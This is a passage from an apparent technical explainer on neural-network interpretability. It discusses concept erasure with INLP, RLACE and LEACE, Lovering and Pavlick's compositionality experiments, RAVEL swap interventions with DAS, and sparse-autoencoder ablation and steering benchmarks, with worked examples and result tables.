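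So the removal was incomplete, even though the layout probe had stopped working, probably because the probe was frozen. Lovering and Pavlick's specification applies the same `has_concept` function to the vector before and after the ablation, and a frozen probe can fail when the attribute is still readable in another direction.

The four red and blue pictures from the comparison of removal methods can reproduce the whole pattern. The colour probe subtracts the first number from the second, and one round of INLP removes the direction it uses. We can add a classifier that identifies each picture by finding the nearest of the four original vectors. It is also linear, because finding the nearest vector means comparing four weighted sums, each with a constant added.

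| Picture | Original vector | After one round of INLP | Colour probe's score | Nearest original vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0 | Red circle |
| Blue circle | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | Blue circle |
| Red square | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | 0 | Red square |
| Blue square | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0 | Blue square |

The colour probe can no longer distinguish the colours, while a shape probe that uses the first number still gets every picture right. The network therefore passes the removal test by these two probes, but the classifier still labels all four pictures correctly, including their colours. Another round of INLP turns every vector into (0, 0) and destroys the shape as well, much as extra rounds damaged everything in the image networks.

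LEACE would have passed both tests here. It moves both circles to (1, 1), which is equally far from the original red and blue circles, so the classifier could not identify the colour better than by chance but would still recognise a circle. The ablation alone caused the failure in this example, since a better method can separate the network's representations of colour and shape.

None of this shows that the same thing happened in the image networks, but it does make their success weaker evidence. The removal test requires that the target be gone and that the other constituents survive. The evidence for the first comes from only one probe, and the second is easy to meet when the ablation removes little. Lovering and Pavlick's result fits best with the outcome in which the target and the other constituents are all still detectable, so it remains unknown whether removing layout completely would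 have damaged shape.

### How little one step of INLP removes

Tests on language models suggest that a single step of INLP often removes very little. Ravfogel and colleagues applied one step to BERT's vectors for short biographies. RLACE hides gender in these vectors by removing one direction, but the INLP step lowered accuracy on gender only from 99.3% to 99.0%, and accuracy on profession barely changed. After they trained BERT further to recognise professions, one step of INLP lowered gender accuracy from 96.9% to 93.5%, while removing one direction with RLACE lowered it to 54.6%.

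Lovering and Pavlick stopped after one step because they expected it to remove the concept's most salient direction. But that is generally not the direction whose removal hides the concept from a classifier. This surprised Shauli Ravfogel, first author on the INLP and RLACE papers. In a comment on the LessWrong post *a mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, he recalls that the RLACE paper began as an attempt to prove that INLP was optimal.

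The post itself describes the same pattern in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After one classifier's gender direction was removed, a new classifier still recognised gender with 90% accuracy, down from 95%, and the model's output hardly changed. Removing RLACE's direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first, reduced accuracy to about 50%. It also changed the text more, and GPT-2 sometimes wrote "she" where "he" would have been more appropriate. The post gives similar results for the political left and right.

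Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, INLP's first step completely removes a different feature that the classifier needs for its main task and leaves the target's own features untouched. Those conditions involve a probe that relies on the other feature. Such reliance is less likely when the classes are balanced, as Lovering and Pavlick's are.

The number of values also matters. Lovering and Pavlick describe each step as removing one direction, but three layouts may take two directions to represent, so removing even the best single direction would leave some layouts distinguishable. This can't fully explain the failures, since the networks also failed for stroke, which has only two values.

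### Redundant copies

Lovering and Pavlick interpret the failure to mean that the probe and the classifier rely on different parts of the vector. This could happen, for example, if the network stores the same information more than once.

Suppose a vector has two numbers, both 1 for horizontal pictures and −1 for vertical ones. A probe might learn to use only the second number, while the classifier uses only the first. Removing the probe's direction sets the second number to zero, and the classifier's answers don't change. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the classifier does not use layout.

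Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs of such redundancy in BERT. They split its 768-number vectors into two halves and estimated how much information each half carried about a word's depth in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The first half carried 2.2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second 2.6. If the halves had held separate information, the whole vector would have carried about 4.8 nats, but the estimate was 2.7. So most of the information about depth in one half was also in the other.

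To fix this, they hide a random selection of the numbers from the probe in each training batch. The probe can't depend on any one copy, so it learns to use them all. In the example with two numbers, it would use both, and removing its direction, (1, 1), would turn every vector into (0, 0).

Tucker and colleagues used these probes to edit vectors rather than erase information from them. In "The man saw the girl and the dog [blank] tall", the missing verb can be singular or plural, depending on the reading. They changed BERT's vectors to favour one reading and checked whether the model's choice of verb changed to match. Edits made with the new probes had a much larger effect than those made with ordinary probes for word depth, which had little or no effect. They also found evidence, missed by earlier probes, that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used sentence structure.

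The same could be true of the image networks, although evidence about grammar in BERT doesn't establish it. Redundancy can also be a reason an ablation is incomplete, since the ablation can miss a second copy.

### A separate symbol for the composite

Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" but also have a separate symbol for "horizontal oval". If the classifier uses only the composite symbol, removing the constituents won't affect its answers.

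This explanation differs because a better linear removal might not help. In the invented vectors below, the first number encodes shape, the second encodes layout, and the third depends on the combination of the two.

| Picture | Original vector | After removing layout |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal oval | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Vertical oval | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Horizontal rectangle | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
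| Vertical rectangle | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) |

After the removal, the horizontal pictures and the vertical pictures both average (0, 0, 0). By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe trained on all four pictures can predict layout better than a constant guess. Yet each edited vector is still closest to its own original, so a classifier that picks the nearest original names every picture correctly. Even a complete linear erasure would therefore pass the removal test but fail the causal test.

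The remaining layout information is linear only within a single shape. Among ovals, a positive third number means horizontal, but among rectangles it means vertical. Testing new layout probes on the edited vectors could therefore tell the two explanations apart. If one probe works across all shapes and strokes, the ablation missed part of a shared code for layout. If probes work only within a single combination of shape and stroke, the classifier is using something specific to each combination.

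According to Lovering and Pavlick, a separate composite symbol could still be compatible with Fodor's view, depending on whether the network can represent "horizontal oval" without also representing "oval".

### A rerun with other removal methods

A later project, *Testing Concept Ablation Algorithms*, extends Lovering's work at Brown University and repeats the tests with other removal methods. Its undated page compares three methods on the same 18 classes, using CLIP's vision transformer, and presents the results mainly in plots, with few exact figures.

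INLP behaved much as it had in the original experiment. One step lowered the probes' accuracy, but the classifier still labeled the pictures correctly. Removing more directions severely damaged every attribute. Some values, including ovals, were harder to remove than others.

With RLACE, the classifier's accuracy fell along with the probes' accuracy. RLACE had to remove more than one direction, but removing 15 or more hurt performance. It was also sensitive to how long the search ran, and the default of 75,000 iterations often did worse than 10,000.

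This is the best available evidence that the original causal failure was largely due to INLP, at least for this network. If the classifier had relied only on separate composite symbols, an ablation aimed at layout in general should have left its answers mostly intact. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an ablation that removes several directions may also delete parts of the vector specific to certain combinations. According to the page, accuracy on the other attributes generally stayed high, but removing one attribute sometimes affected others.

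The third method, which Tucker, Qian and Levy introduced in 2021, uses gradients to change the vector little by little until a probe detects a different value, such as a vertical layout instead of a horizontal one. These edits changed the class that the network named and largely preserved the other attributes. Layout was the easiest attribute to change and stroke the hardest. The method worked better on later layers and when the probe had three layers instead of one. Like other replacement methods, it puts a new value in the slot, so it doesn't test what happens when the slot is empty.

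No one seems to have rerun the experiment with LEACE, SPLICE or MANCE. LEACE would be especially informative because it guarantees complete linear removal. If the classifier could still distinguish layouts afterwards, incomplete linear removal of the shared layout code would no longer be a plausible explanation.

### Looking for the composite in later layers

In most of their experiments, Lovering and Pavlick edited only the network's final vector. They wondered whether this was too late. A network might represent "oval" and "horizontal" in early layers and combine them into "dax" in later ones. The parts would then have caused the answer, but removing them from the final vector would have no effect.

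They trained new classifiers at several layers of each network, one set to detect the three constituents and a separate classifier to identify the class directly. If the network builds the composite from its constituents, the class should not become recognisable at an earlier layer than the constituents, and errors in identifying the class should follow from errors in detecting the constituents.

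The overall accuracies fitted this idea fairly well. Classes became recognisable only after their constituents did. In most networks, the direct classifier was about as accurate as expected from combining the three probes. For example, if the probes are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right for about 50% of pictures. The direct classifier often did slightly better than predicted in this way, especially in the networks trained from scratch.

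The probes' errors did not reliably predict the classifier's errors. If the shape probe mistakes the ovals in a dax for rectangles, the direct classifier should call the picture a "blick". Lovering and Pavlick measured how well the probes' combined answers predicted the classifier's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. Although the probes and the classifier were wrong about equally often, they were wrong about different pictures, and agreement was low until the final layer in most networks, with CLIP's vision transformer as a possible exception.

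Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive. At an early layer, a network may not yet distinguish ovals from rectangles at all. The probe's and classifier's outputs would then be random and independent, so they would agree only half the time and seem unrelated, even if both depended on the same unclear representation of shape.

Even high agreement between the probes and the direct classifier would not have shown that the whole depends on the parts. The researchers had trained both on the same vectors, and two classifiers can make the same mistakes without one depending on the other. A stronger test would remove "oval" at an early layer, let the network process the edited vector, and check whether "dax" still appears at the end. In her talk, Pavlick said only that the parts "might be causally implicated" in the whole, and that the pretrained transformer might do better on such tests.

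### Limits of the experiment

The researchers added a classifier to each of the three pretrained networks and trained it on that network's final vectors to name the class. Its behaviour shows what a linear classifier learns to use to tell 18 classes apart, but CLIP's own way of matching pictures to captions might depend on layout differently.

The pictures are also artificial. Lovering and Pavlick chose them to be sure what the constituents were, which they describe as giving Fodor the benefit of the doubt. In photographs, it is often unclear which concepts make up a scene, and some combinations of attributes are usually more common than others. A network that separates ovals from their layout may not separate a nurse from a hospital as well.

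Finally, the constituents combine only by conjunction. Pavlick began her talk with a harder case, the difference between a cat on a mat and a mat on a cat. A network could pass all four tests without being able to represent that difference.

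## Changing one attribute in a language model and checking the others

In the image experiment, Lovering and Pavlick had to train a classifier to test which attributes still affected the answer after an edit. A language model already answers questions, so researchers can change one attribute of a city inside the model, such as its continent, and then ask about its continent, language and country. In the best results, most of the other answers stay the same, but closely related attributes such as country and language tend to change together. This may happen because of how the model stores the attributes, because of the editing method, or because a country largely determines its language.

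### Giving Paris the continent of Tokyo

A language model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Europe". Suppose researchers run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record its activation vector for Tokyo. They take the part of that vector that they think encodes the continent, replace the same part of the Paris vector with it, and let the model complete the Paris sentence. If the answer changes to "Asia", that part affects the model's answers about continents.

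They then make the same change while the model completes "People in Paris speak". If the model still answers "French", the change did not affect the language attribute, but if it answers "Japanese", the change altered both attributes. This method is called a swap intervention, or interchange intervention. The example comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on such swaps.

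Swapping an attribute means removing one vector's component along the attribute's direction and adding another vector's component in its place. Suppose the vector for Paris is (3, 1), the vector for Tokyo is (−2, −1), and the continent direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier projection example. Paris's component along this direction is 2.6, and Tokyo's is −2.0. Removing Paris's component leaves (1.44, −1.08). Adding Tokyo's, −2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6), gives (0.24, −2.68). The new vector has Tokyo's component of −2.0 along the continent direction and keeps Paris's component of 1.8 at right angles to it.

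Like other replacement methods, a swap gives the later layers a familiar kind of value but doesn't test for an empty slot. It also avoids the information loss caused by fully erasing one of two correlated attributes, so a model with separate slots for country and language could represent a French-speaking city in Japan, even if no such city appeared in its training data.

### Cause and isolation scores

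RAVEL covers five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. For a city, these are its country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. Huang and colleagues compute two scores for each attribute:

- Cause is how often the answer about the swapped attribute changes to the other entity's value, for example from "Europe" to "Asia".
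- Isolation is how often the answers about the other attributes stay the same, averaged over those attributes.

The disentanglement score is the average of the cause and isolation scores. If swapping the continent works 70% of the time and the other answers stay the same 90% of the time, the disentanglement score is 80%. An edit that did nothing would have a cause score near zero and almost perfect isolation, so the baseline for comparing results is close to 50%, not zero.

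The researchers kept only entities and questions on which the model was already accurate (94% to 97% before any edit). They tested each method on entities it had not been trained on and, separately, on new wordings of the questions, which they call new contexts.

### Learning a subspace from the model's answers

Nobody knows in advance which directions encode the continent. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which Atticus Geiger and other researchers introduced in 2023, learns them by trial and error:

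1. Start with a small set of random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Take two prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Tokyo, and swap the parts of their vectors that lie along those directions.
3. Run the rest of the model and compare its answer with the one the swap should produce, "Asia".
4. Adjust the directions to make that answer more likely, leaving the model's own weights unchanged.
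5. Repeat with many other pairs.

If the rows of W are the learned directions, the edited vector is

h′ = (I − WᵀW) h(Paris) + WᵀW h(Tokyo)

DAS learns directions that change the model's answer, whereas a probe learns directions from which an attribute can be read. When DAS succeeds, it therefore shows that the model's later layers respond to the part of the vector it found.

Nothing in these steps discourages DAS from choosing directions that also change the language. Multi-task DAS, which Huang and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty for this:

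total loss = loss on the swapped attribute + average loss on the other attributes

The first term is low when the answer about the continent becomes "Asia". The second is low when the answers about language, country and other attributes remain those for Paris. The researchers tried subspaces of 32 to 2,048 dimensions in vectors of 4,096 numbers. Larger subspaces generally raised cause and lowered isolation.

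### Results for Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues ran RAVEL on Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta. They edited the vector at the last token of the entity's name and compared several ways of choosing what to swap. One used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activation vectors as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. It is trained without labels, so the researchers had to pick the features for each attribute afterwards. The table gives disentanglement scores averaged over the five entity types.

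| What the swap replaces | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Directions found by RLACE | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected numbers in the vector | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| Selected numbers, also trained for isolation | 53.7% | 53.9% |
| Subspace found by DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Subspace found by multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

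The first three methods did little or no better than an edit that changes nothing. Even multi-task DAS scored only 10 to 16 points higher than such an edit. Cities were easier than the average entity. The next table gives the scores for new cities, which show what the extra training for isolation achieved.

| Attribute swapped | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
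|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Latitude | 63.2% | 52.7% | 47.6% | 91.4% |
| Longitude | 56.6% | 50.3% | 46.0% | 93.1% |
| Time zone | 74.0% | 71.0% | 62.4% | 92.9% |

With multi-task DAS, isolation rose from 51% to 90% on average, so much of the damage under plain DAS came from the method. But cause fell from 73% to 57%, because multi-task DAS protected the other attributes partly by changing the target less often. When the questions were reworded, it changed the language attribute in only 20% of cases.

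Isolation can also be high when two attributes always change together, because the score is an average over the five other attributes. If swapping the country always changed the language and nothing else, isolation would still be 80%, close to the 82.7% in the table. Huang and colleagues therefore also looked at each pair separately. Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent but could not fully separate country from language or latitude from longitude.

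Separation improved with depth. For the country of new cities, isolation rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the disentanglement score peaked. One possible reason is that early layers mainly encode the city's identity and later layers look up its attributes. Swapping the identity at that early stage would then change every attribute at once.

### Model, method or facts

Suppose a swap changes the country that a model assigns to Paris from France to Japan. RAVEL still counts "French" as the right answer when the model is asked for the city's language. But a model that works out a city's language from its country would reasonably answer "Japanese", even if it represented the two attributes separately. Huang and colleagues describe the changes in such pairs as "seemingly unavoidable ripple effects".

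This explanation predicts that changing the country will change the language, but not the other way around. Plain DAS found effects in both directions, but this is only weak evidence against the explanation, because a language such as Japanese also strongly suggests one country.

Time zones are more clearly tied to another attribute by fact. Many of the expected answers include the continent, as in "Asia/Shanghai", so a swap that changes the continent can hardly leave the time zone unchanged. Verb forms are even harder to separate. If only the past tense of "walk" is swapped for that of "talk", the model should answer "talked" for the past tense and still answer "walks" for the present. Plain DAS changed the past tense of new verbs in 92.0% of cases but had an isolation score of 11.9%. Multi-task DAS had an isolation score of 88.4% but changed the past tense in only 1.2% of cases. The model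 probably represents the verb and derives its forms from it, so there may be no separate past tense to swap.

Huang and colleagues chose latitude and longitude as a weakly correlated pair whose answers have the same format, since both are numbers. Correlation between the facts therefore can't easily explain why it is hard to change one without changing the other. The difficulty probably lies in how the model stores the two or in how researchers edit the model.

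All five methods that trained on labels had trouble with the same pairs, although their training objectives differed. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the model or the facts, but it could also come from limits the methods shared. Each edited one vector at the end of the entity's name and swapped either individual numbers or a linear subspace. If the model spreads a city's longitude over several tokens, or stores it nonlinearly, all five would miss part of it.

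### Newer models and independent variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated part of RAVEL on Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as part of a broader benchmark, *MIB*. They swapped a city's continent, country or language. Half of the questions were about the swapped attribute and half about another, so an edit that does nothing again scores about 50%, or somewhat more when the two cities share a value. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each method's best layer.

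| What the swap replaces | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace found by DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Selected numbers in the vector | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| The whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

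DAS did best again, and sparse-autoencoder features were generally no better than the individual numbers in the vector. DAS did worst on country in both models, perhaps partly because the attributes are related in the real world. A country determines the continent and largely determines the language, so a country swap has to leave two dependent attributes unchanged, whereas a continent determines neither the country nor the language.

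The same benchmark includes multiple-choice questions, in which the position of the right option and the letter beside it can vary independently. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. In the first, the options are labelled X, C, P and A, and the second option is right. In the other, they are labelled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is right. Swapping in only the position from the other prompt should change the first prompt's answer from C to A, whereas swapping in only the letter should change it to D. At the best layers, DAS produced the expected answer in 93% of position swaps in Gemma and 91% in Llama, and in 97% and 100% of letter swaps, respectively.

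These figures don't isolate the effect of the facts, because the task is easier in other ways and the best layers for the two variables may differ. But they show that DAS can separate variables in these models when no facts about the world connect them.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues also looked for the carried 1 in two-digit addition, as in 17 + 25, but no method did better than chance in Gemma. They suggest that the model may not represent a carried 1 at all, or may represent it nonlinearly.

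Better training can also raise the scores. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained multi-task DAS together with a learned selection of dimensions on Gemma-2-2B for *SAEBench*, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders. It reached a disentanglement score of 0.87 on the same three city attributes and three attributes of Nobel laureates. In MIB, DAS's best scores on the three city attributes averaged 74%. The two benchmarks use different data, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but both use the same model, so the lower score can't be taken as the best score possible with that model.

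DAS normally needs the correct answer for every pair of prompts. Muratore and Mathis replace these answers with a list of possible answers and a rule. In RAVEL, the rule depends on the question:

- If the question is about the swapped attribute, the model's probabilities for the listed answers should become those it gives for the other city.
- If the question is about something else, they should stay as they were.

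The method takes all its probabilities from the model, so it also works where the model is wrong about the facts. On MIB it performed about as well as supervised training with the same amount of data, so a lack of correct labels is probably not what limits DAS.

Muratore and Mathis note that even when a swap succeeds, the learned subspace can have changed the answer through a pathway unrelated to the attribute it is supposed to represent. They also avoid nonlinear methods, because a sufficiently flexible edit can succeed without revealing much about the model. RAVEL's tests on new entities and wordings offer some protection, since a subspace that relies only on quirks of the training prompts should fail them.

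### Finding the inputs on which a swap works

An average score of 70% could mean that a swap works fairly well everywhere, or perfectly for some cities and badly for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases. They link two inputs if swapping between them works in both directions, then look for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked.

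They demonstrate this on a small GPT-2 model trained to work out "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true or false. DAS found a subspace that seemed to encode the final answer, and swapping it gave the right result about 78% of the time. In one large group of inputs, almost all had "A and B" false. The answer for those inputs is C, so a subspace that encodes only C looks as if it encodes the answer. DAS had found a real part of the calculation, but the researchers had given it the wrong label, so the failed swaps were not random errors.

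The same analysis could help explain the trouble with country and language. If swaps failed mainly for countries whose language is spoken almost nowhere else, the likely cause would be the real-world link between the two attributes. If swaps failed just as often for countries that share Spanish or Arabic, the model or the method would be a more likely cause.

### Ablating the features of a sparse autoencoder

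SAEBench also has tests that delete features instead of swapping them, which brings them closer to the removal test. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, works as follows:

1. Take texts from several classes, such as biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. Train a separate probe to recognise each class from the language model's vectors.
2. For each class, find the sparse-autoencoder features that contribute most to its probe. The main results use 20 features.
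3. Set those features to zero and measure the accuracy of every probe.
4. Subtract the average fall for the other classes from the average fall for the targeted class.

If ablating the attorney features lowers accuracy on attorneys by 25 points and accuracy on the other professions by 2, the result for attorneys is the difference, 23 points.

Karvonen and colleagues consider zeroing a stronger test than swapping. Changing a few influential features can change a model's answer even if the concept is spread over many more. Zeroing only those few leaves the rest for the probe to use. A high score therefore requires a small set of features that captures most of the concept.

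The test still differs from the removal test in three ways. Attorney and dentist are alternative values of one attribute, whereas a picture's shape and layout are two attributes of the same thing, so separating professions doesn't show that a model can lose a person's profession and keep their gender. The score also doesn't require accuracy on the target to fall to chance, and the test never runs the edited vector through the rest of the language model.

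A companion test involves two attributes, profession and gender. The researchers train a classifier on a biased sample in which, for example, all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so the classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. They then zero the features most associated with gender and measure how much better the classifier identifies professions in a balanced sample. The classifier can improve only if the ablation removes information about gender and leaves enough of the information about profession.

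Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 sparse autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features at the same time, did best on most measures of separation. Most other types separated concepts less well as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. The researchers suspect that larger autoencoders split one concept into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them leaves the rest in place.

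Another flaw is absorption. An autoencoder that has a feature for pigs can activate fewer features by learning a second one for "mammals except pigs". Ablating the apparent mammal feature then doesn't change how the model represents pigs. In both cases, the ablation would fail because of the autoencoder, not the language model.

*C²R* (2026) introduced a training method that reduces both splitting and absorption, but swaps made with the resulting autoencoders scored about the same on RAVEL as swaps made with ordinary ones.

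Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on targeted probe perturbation than those trained on the finished model. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing the two scores directly, because the probes start from a much lower accuracy in the random model. Even so, a high score alone is not evidence that a language model has learned to keep concepts apart.

### Suppressing a feature only where it signals the target

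A feature that responds to two concepts may respond more strongly to one than the other. Setting it to zero deletes its contribution to both, but a more careful edit could spare one. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*.

Their method estimates the probability that an activation came from the target concept and reduces the activation in proportion. If a value is 80% likely to come from a sports article, the method keeps 20% of it. It does not change values far outside the target's usual range. The researchers scored each edit by the fall in accuracy on the target class minus the average fall on the other classes. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for Gemma with an autoencoder that has about 65,000 features, about 93 of them active at a time.

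| Classes | Partial suppression, model's own neurons | Partial suppression, autoencoder features | Full masking, model's own neurons | Full masking, autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 22.4 | 30.2 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
| News topics | 34.7 | 60.1 | 9.6 | 60.2 |
| Emotions | 5.1 | 23.1 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| Encyclopedia categories | 11.3 | 39.9 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| Types of named entity | 7.9 | 50.7 | 13.4 | 38.2 |

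Partial suppression was more selective on autoencoder features than on the model's own neurons in all five rows, and in 38 of 40 comparisons across all the settings and both accuracy and confidence. Full masking was more selective on autoencoder features in only 19 of 40. So the advantage of a sparse autoencoder depends on how researchers use it, and poor results from zeroing features may be weak evidence about how separable the concepts are.

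The row for news topics shows that accuracy can mislead. Full masking and partial suppression of autoencoder features have almost the same accuracy score, but full masking did much more general damage. Under full masking, confidence fell only 0.6 points more on the target topic than on the other topics, compared with 44.2 points under partial suppression. Full masking also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 4.76, while partial suppression raised it by 0.23.

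Fereidouni and colleagues also measured how much each neuron's or feature's activations differ between concepts. Larger differences went with more selective partial edits, with a correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation may reflect the overall difference between autoencoder features and ordinary neurons, since the calculation pools both. As in targeted probe perturbation, the concepts are competing classes, so the study doesn't show that several attributes of one thing can be separated.

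### Steering one concept and moving several

To rule out the facts as an explanation, researchers need attributes that can occur in any combination. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with four such attributes:

- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

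They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations for about 382,000 of these sentences. They also varied how strongly two values, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, were correlated in the training sentences.

The features looked well separated when judged by correlations. Most were informative about only one concept, and simple probes could recover every concept from the features. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, so probes generally needed about ten to reach their full accuracy. From these results, the researchers expected that steering a feature might fail to change its own concept but would rarely disturb the others.

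They then took the feature most correlated with each value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes at the model's last layer measured how much this changed the log-odds of every value. Log-odds are a rescaled form of probability, useful here because separate effects are more likely to add up. The researchers computed two ratios:

- Selectivity is a feature's effect on its own value divided by the sum of its effects on the values of other concepts.
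- Independence is the effect on a value from its own feature divided by the sum of the effects on it from other concepts' features.

A selectivity of 1 here means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect, and values can exceed 1. This measure differs from the one of the same name that Canby and colleagues used for BERT. The table gives averages, with the best single value in brackets.

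| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
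| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

ReLU autoencoders are the standard type, Top-K autoencoders allow only a fixed number of features to be active, and SSAEs learn from the differences between pairs of inputs. Steering moved the intended concept, but every average is below 1, so the combined side effects were typically larger than the intended effect.

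Each side effect on its own was smaller. For a feature that encodes the science domain, the sum covers seven values: two for voice, two for tense and three for sentiment. A selectivity of 0.29 means that the average side effect is about half the size of the intended one, which is still large for attributes that have no logical connection.

Correlation in the autoencoder's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 improved several scores and worsened others. But the language models had already learned from ordinary text, where scientific writing may well use the passive more often than fantasy does. Such correlations could have shaped the models' representations.

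The method may also be at fault. An activation five times the normal maximum may push the model outside the range in which its layers behave normally. Also, the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. Mueller, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work that found little overlap between these two sets of features.

### Why additive effects can still be unselective

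Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested whether the side effects come from features interfering with each other inside the model. They steered two features separately, added up the effects, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The two matched almost exactly, which suggests that interference is not the cause. R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every autoencoder and both models.

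This result is compatible with large side effects, as two invented features show. Feature A is meant to control tense and feature B sentiment.

| Feature steered | Change in tense score | Change in sentiment score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 |
| A and B together | 2 | 4 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, so the features don't interact. But A still changes sentiment.

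If a linear probe with weights w reads the edited vector directly, adding a direction a to the vector changes the probe's score by w · a. Adding a second direction b as well changes the score by w · a + w · b, so the effects add up whatever the directions are. Selectivity is a separate requirement: A is selective only if w · a is zero for the sentiment probe, meaning that a is orthogonal to that probe's weights.

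Putting the two features at right angles doesn't guarantee this either. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), and suppose the model reads sentiment with the weights (0.5, 1). Steering one unit along a still changes sentiment by 0.5. The effect depends on the angle between a feature's direction and the weights that later layers use to read the other concept. Several nonlinear layers lay between the edit and the probes in the experiment, but the high R² shows that they responded almost linearly to these edits.

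Additivity also suggests a way to reduce the side effects. If effects grow in proportion to the strength of the steering, raising A by one unit and lowering B by a third of a unit changes tense by 2 and sentiment by 1 − 1 = 0. The combination is selective even though A alone is not. An unselective feature is therefore weak evidence that one concept can't be changed on its own in the model, because the autoencoder may just have found the wrong direction. Mueller, Lee and colleagues suggest training methods directly for independent effects on the output, as multi-task DAS does by penalising changes to the other attributes.

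## Removing weights instead of directions

Most of the edits described so far changed activation vectors. Researchers can also delete or change a network's weights, the learned numbers it uses to compute those vectors, then test which abilities remain. If the network loses one ability and keeps another, the two rely on at least partly different weights. This sometimes happens in small networks trained on two-part tasks. When researchers edit an image generator to remove one concept, it usually gets worse at generating similar concepts too, although some of that damage comes from the editing method.

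### Training a mask to find a subnetwork

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) tested whether networks handle the two parts of a rule separately. They trained networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In one task, three pictures show one shape inside another and touching it, and the fourth breaks this rule. A network could check for *inside* and *contact* separately, using what the researchers call subroutines, or compare each picture with a learned template for the combination.

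Two other image tasks each paired one of these subroutines with *number*, which checks how many shapes a picture contains. The language tasks used sentences with two words that must agree, either a subject and its verb ("the house near the fields is on fire") or a noun and a pronoun such as "herself". Their subroutines check whether each word is singular or plural.

The image networks were ResNet50 and a wider version of it, and the language network was BERT-Small, which has four layers. The researchers trained three copies of each network per task. One ResNet50 reached only 75.9% accuracy on inside and contact, and all the others exceeded 99%. The researchers also tried vision transformers, which did not get above 86% on any task, and left them out of the analysis.

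To find the weights that a trained network uses for *inside*, they proceeded as follows:

1. Freeze the network's weights and multiply each one by a mask value, where 1 keeps the weight and 0 deletes it.
2. Train the mask on a new task in which the odd picture is the one without a shape inside another, whether or not the shapes touch.
3. Penalise the mask for every weight it keeps, so that the subnetwork stays small.
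4. Run the subnetwork alone. Then reverse the mask, which deletes the subnetwork, and run what remains.
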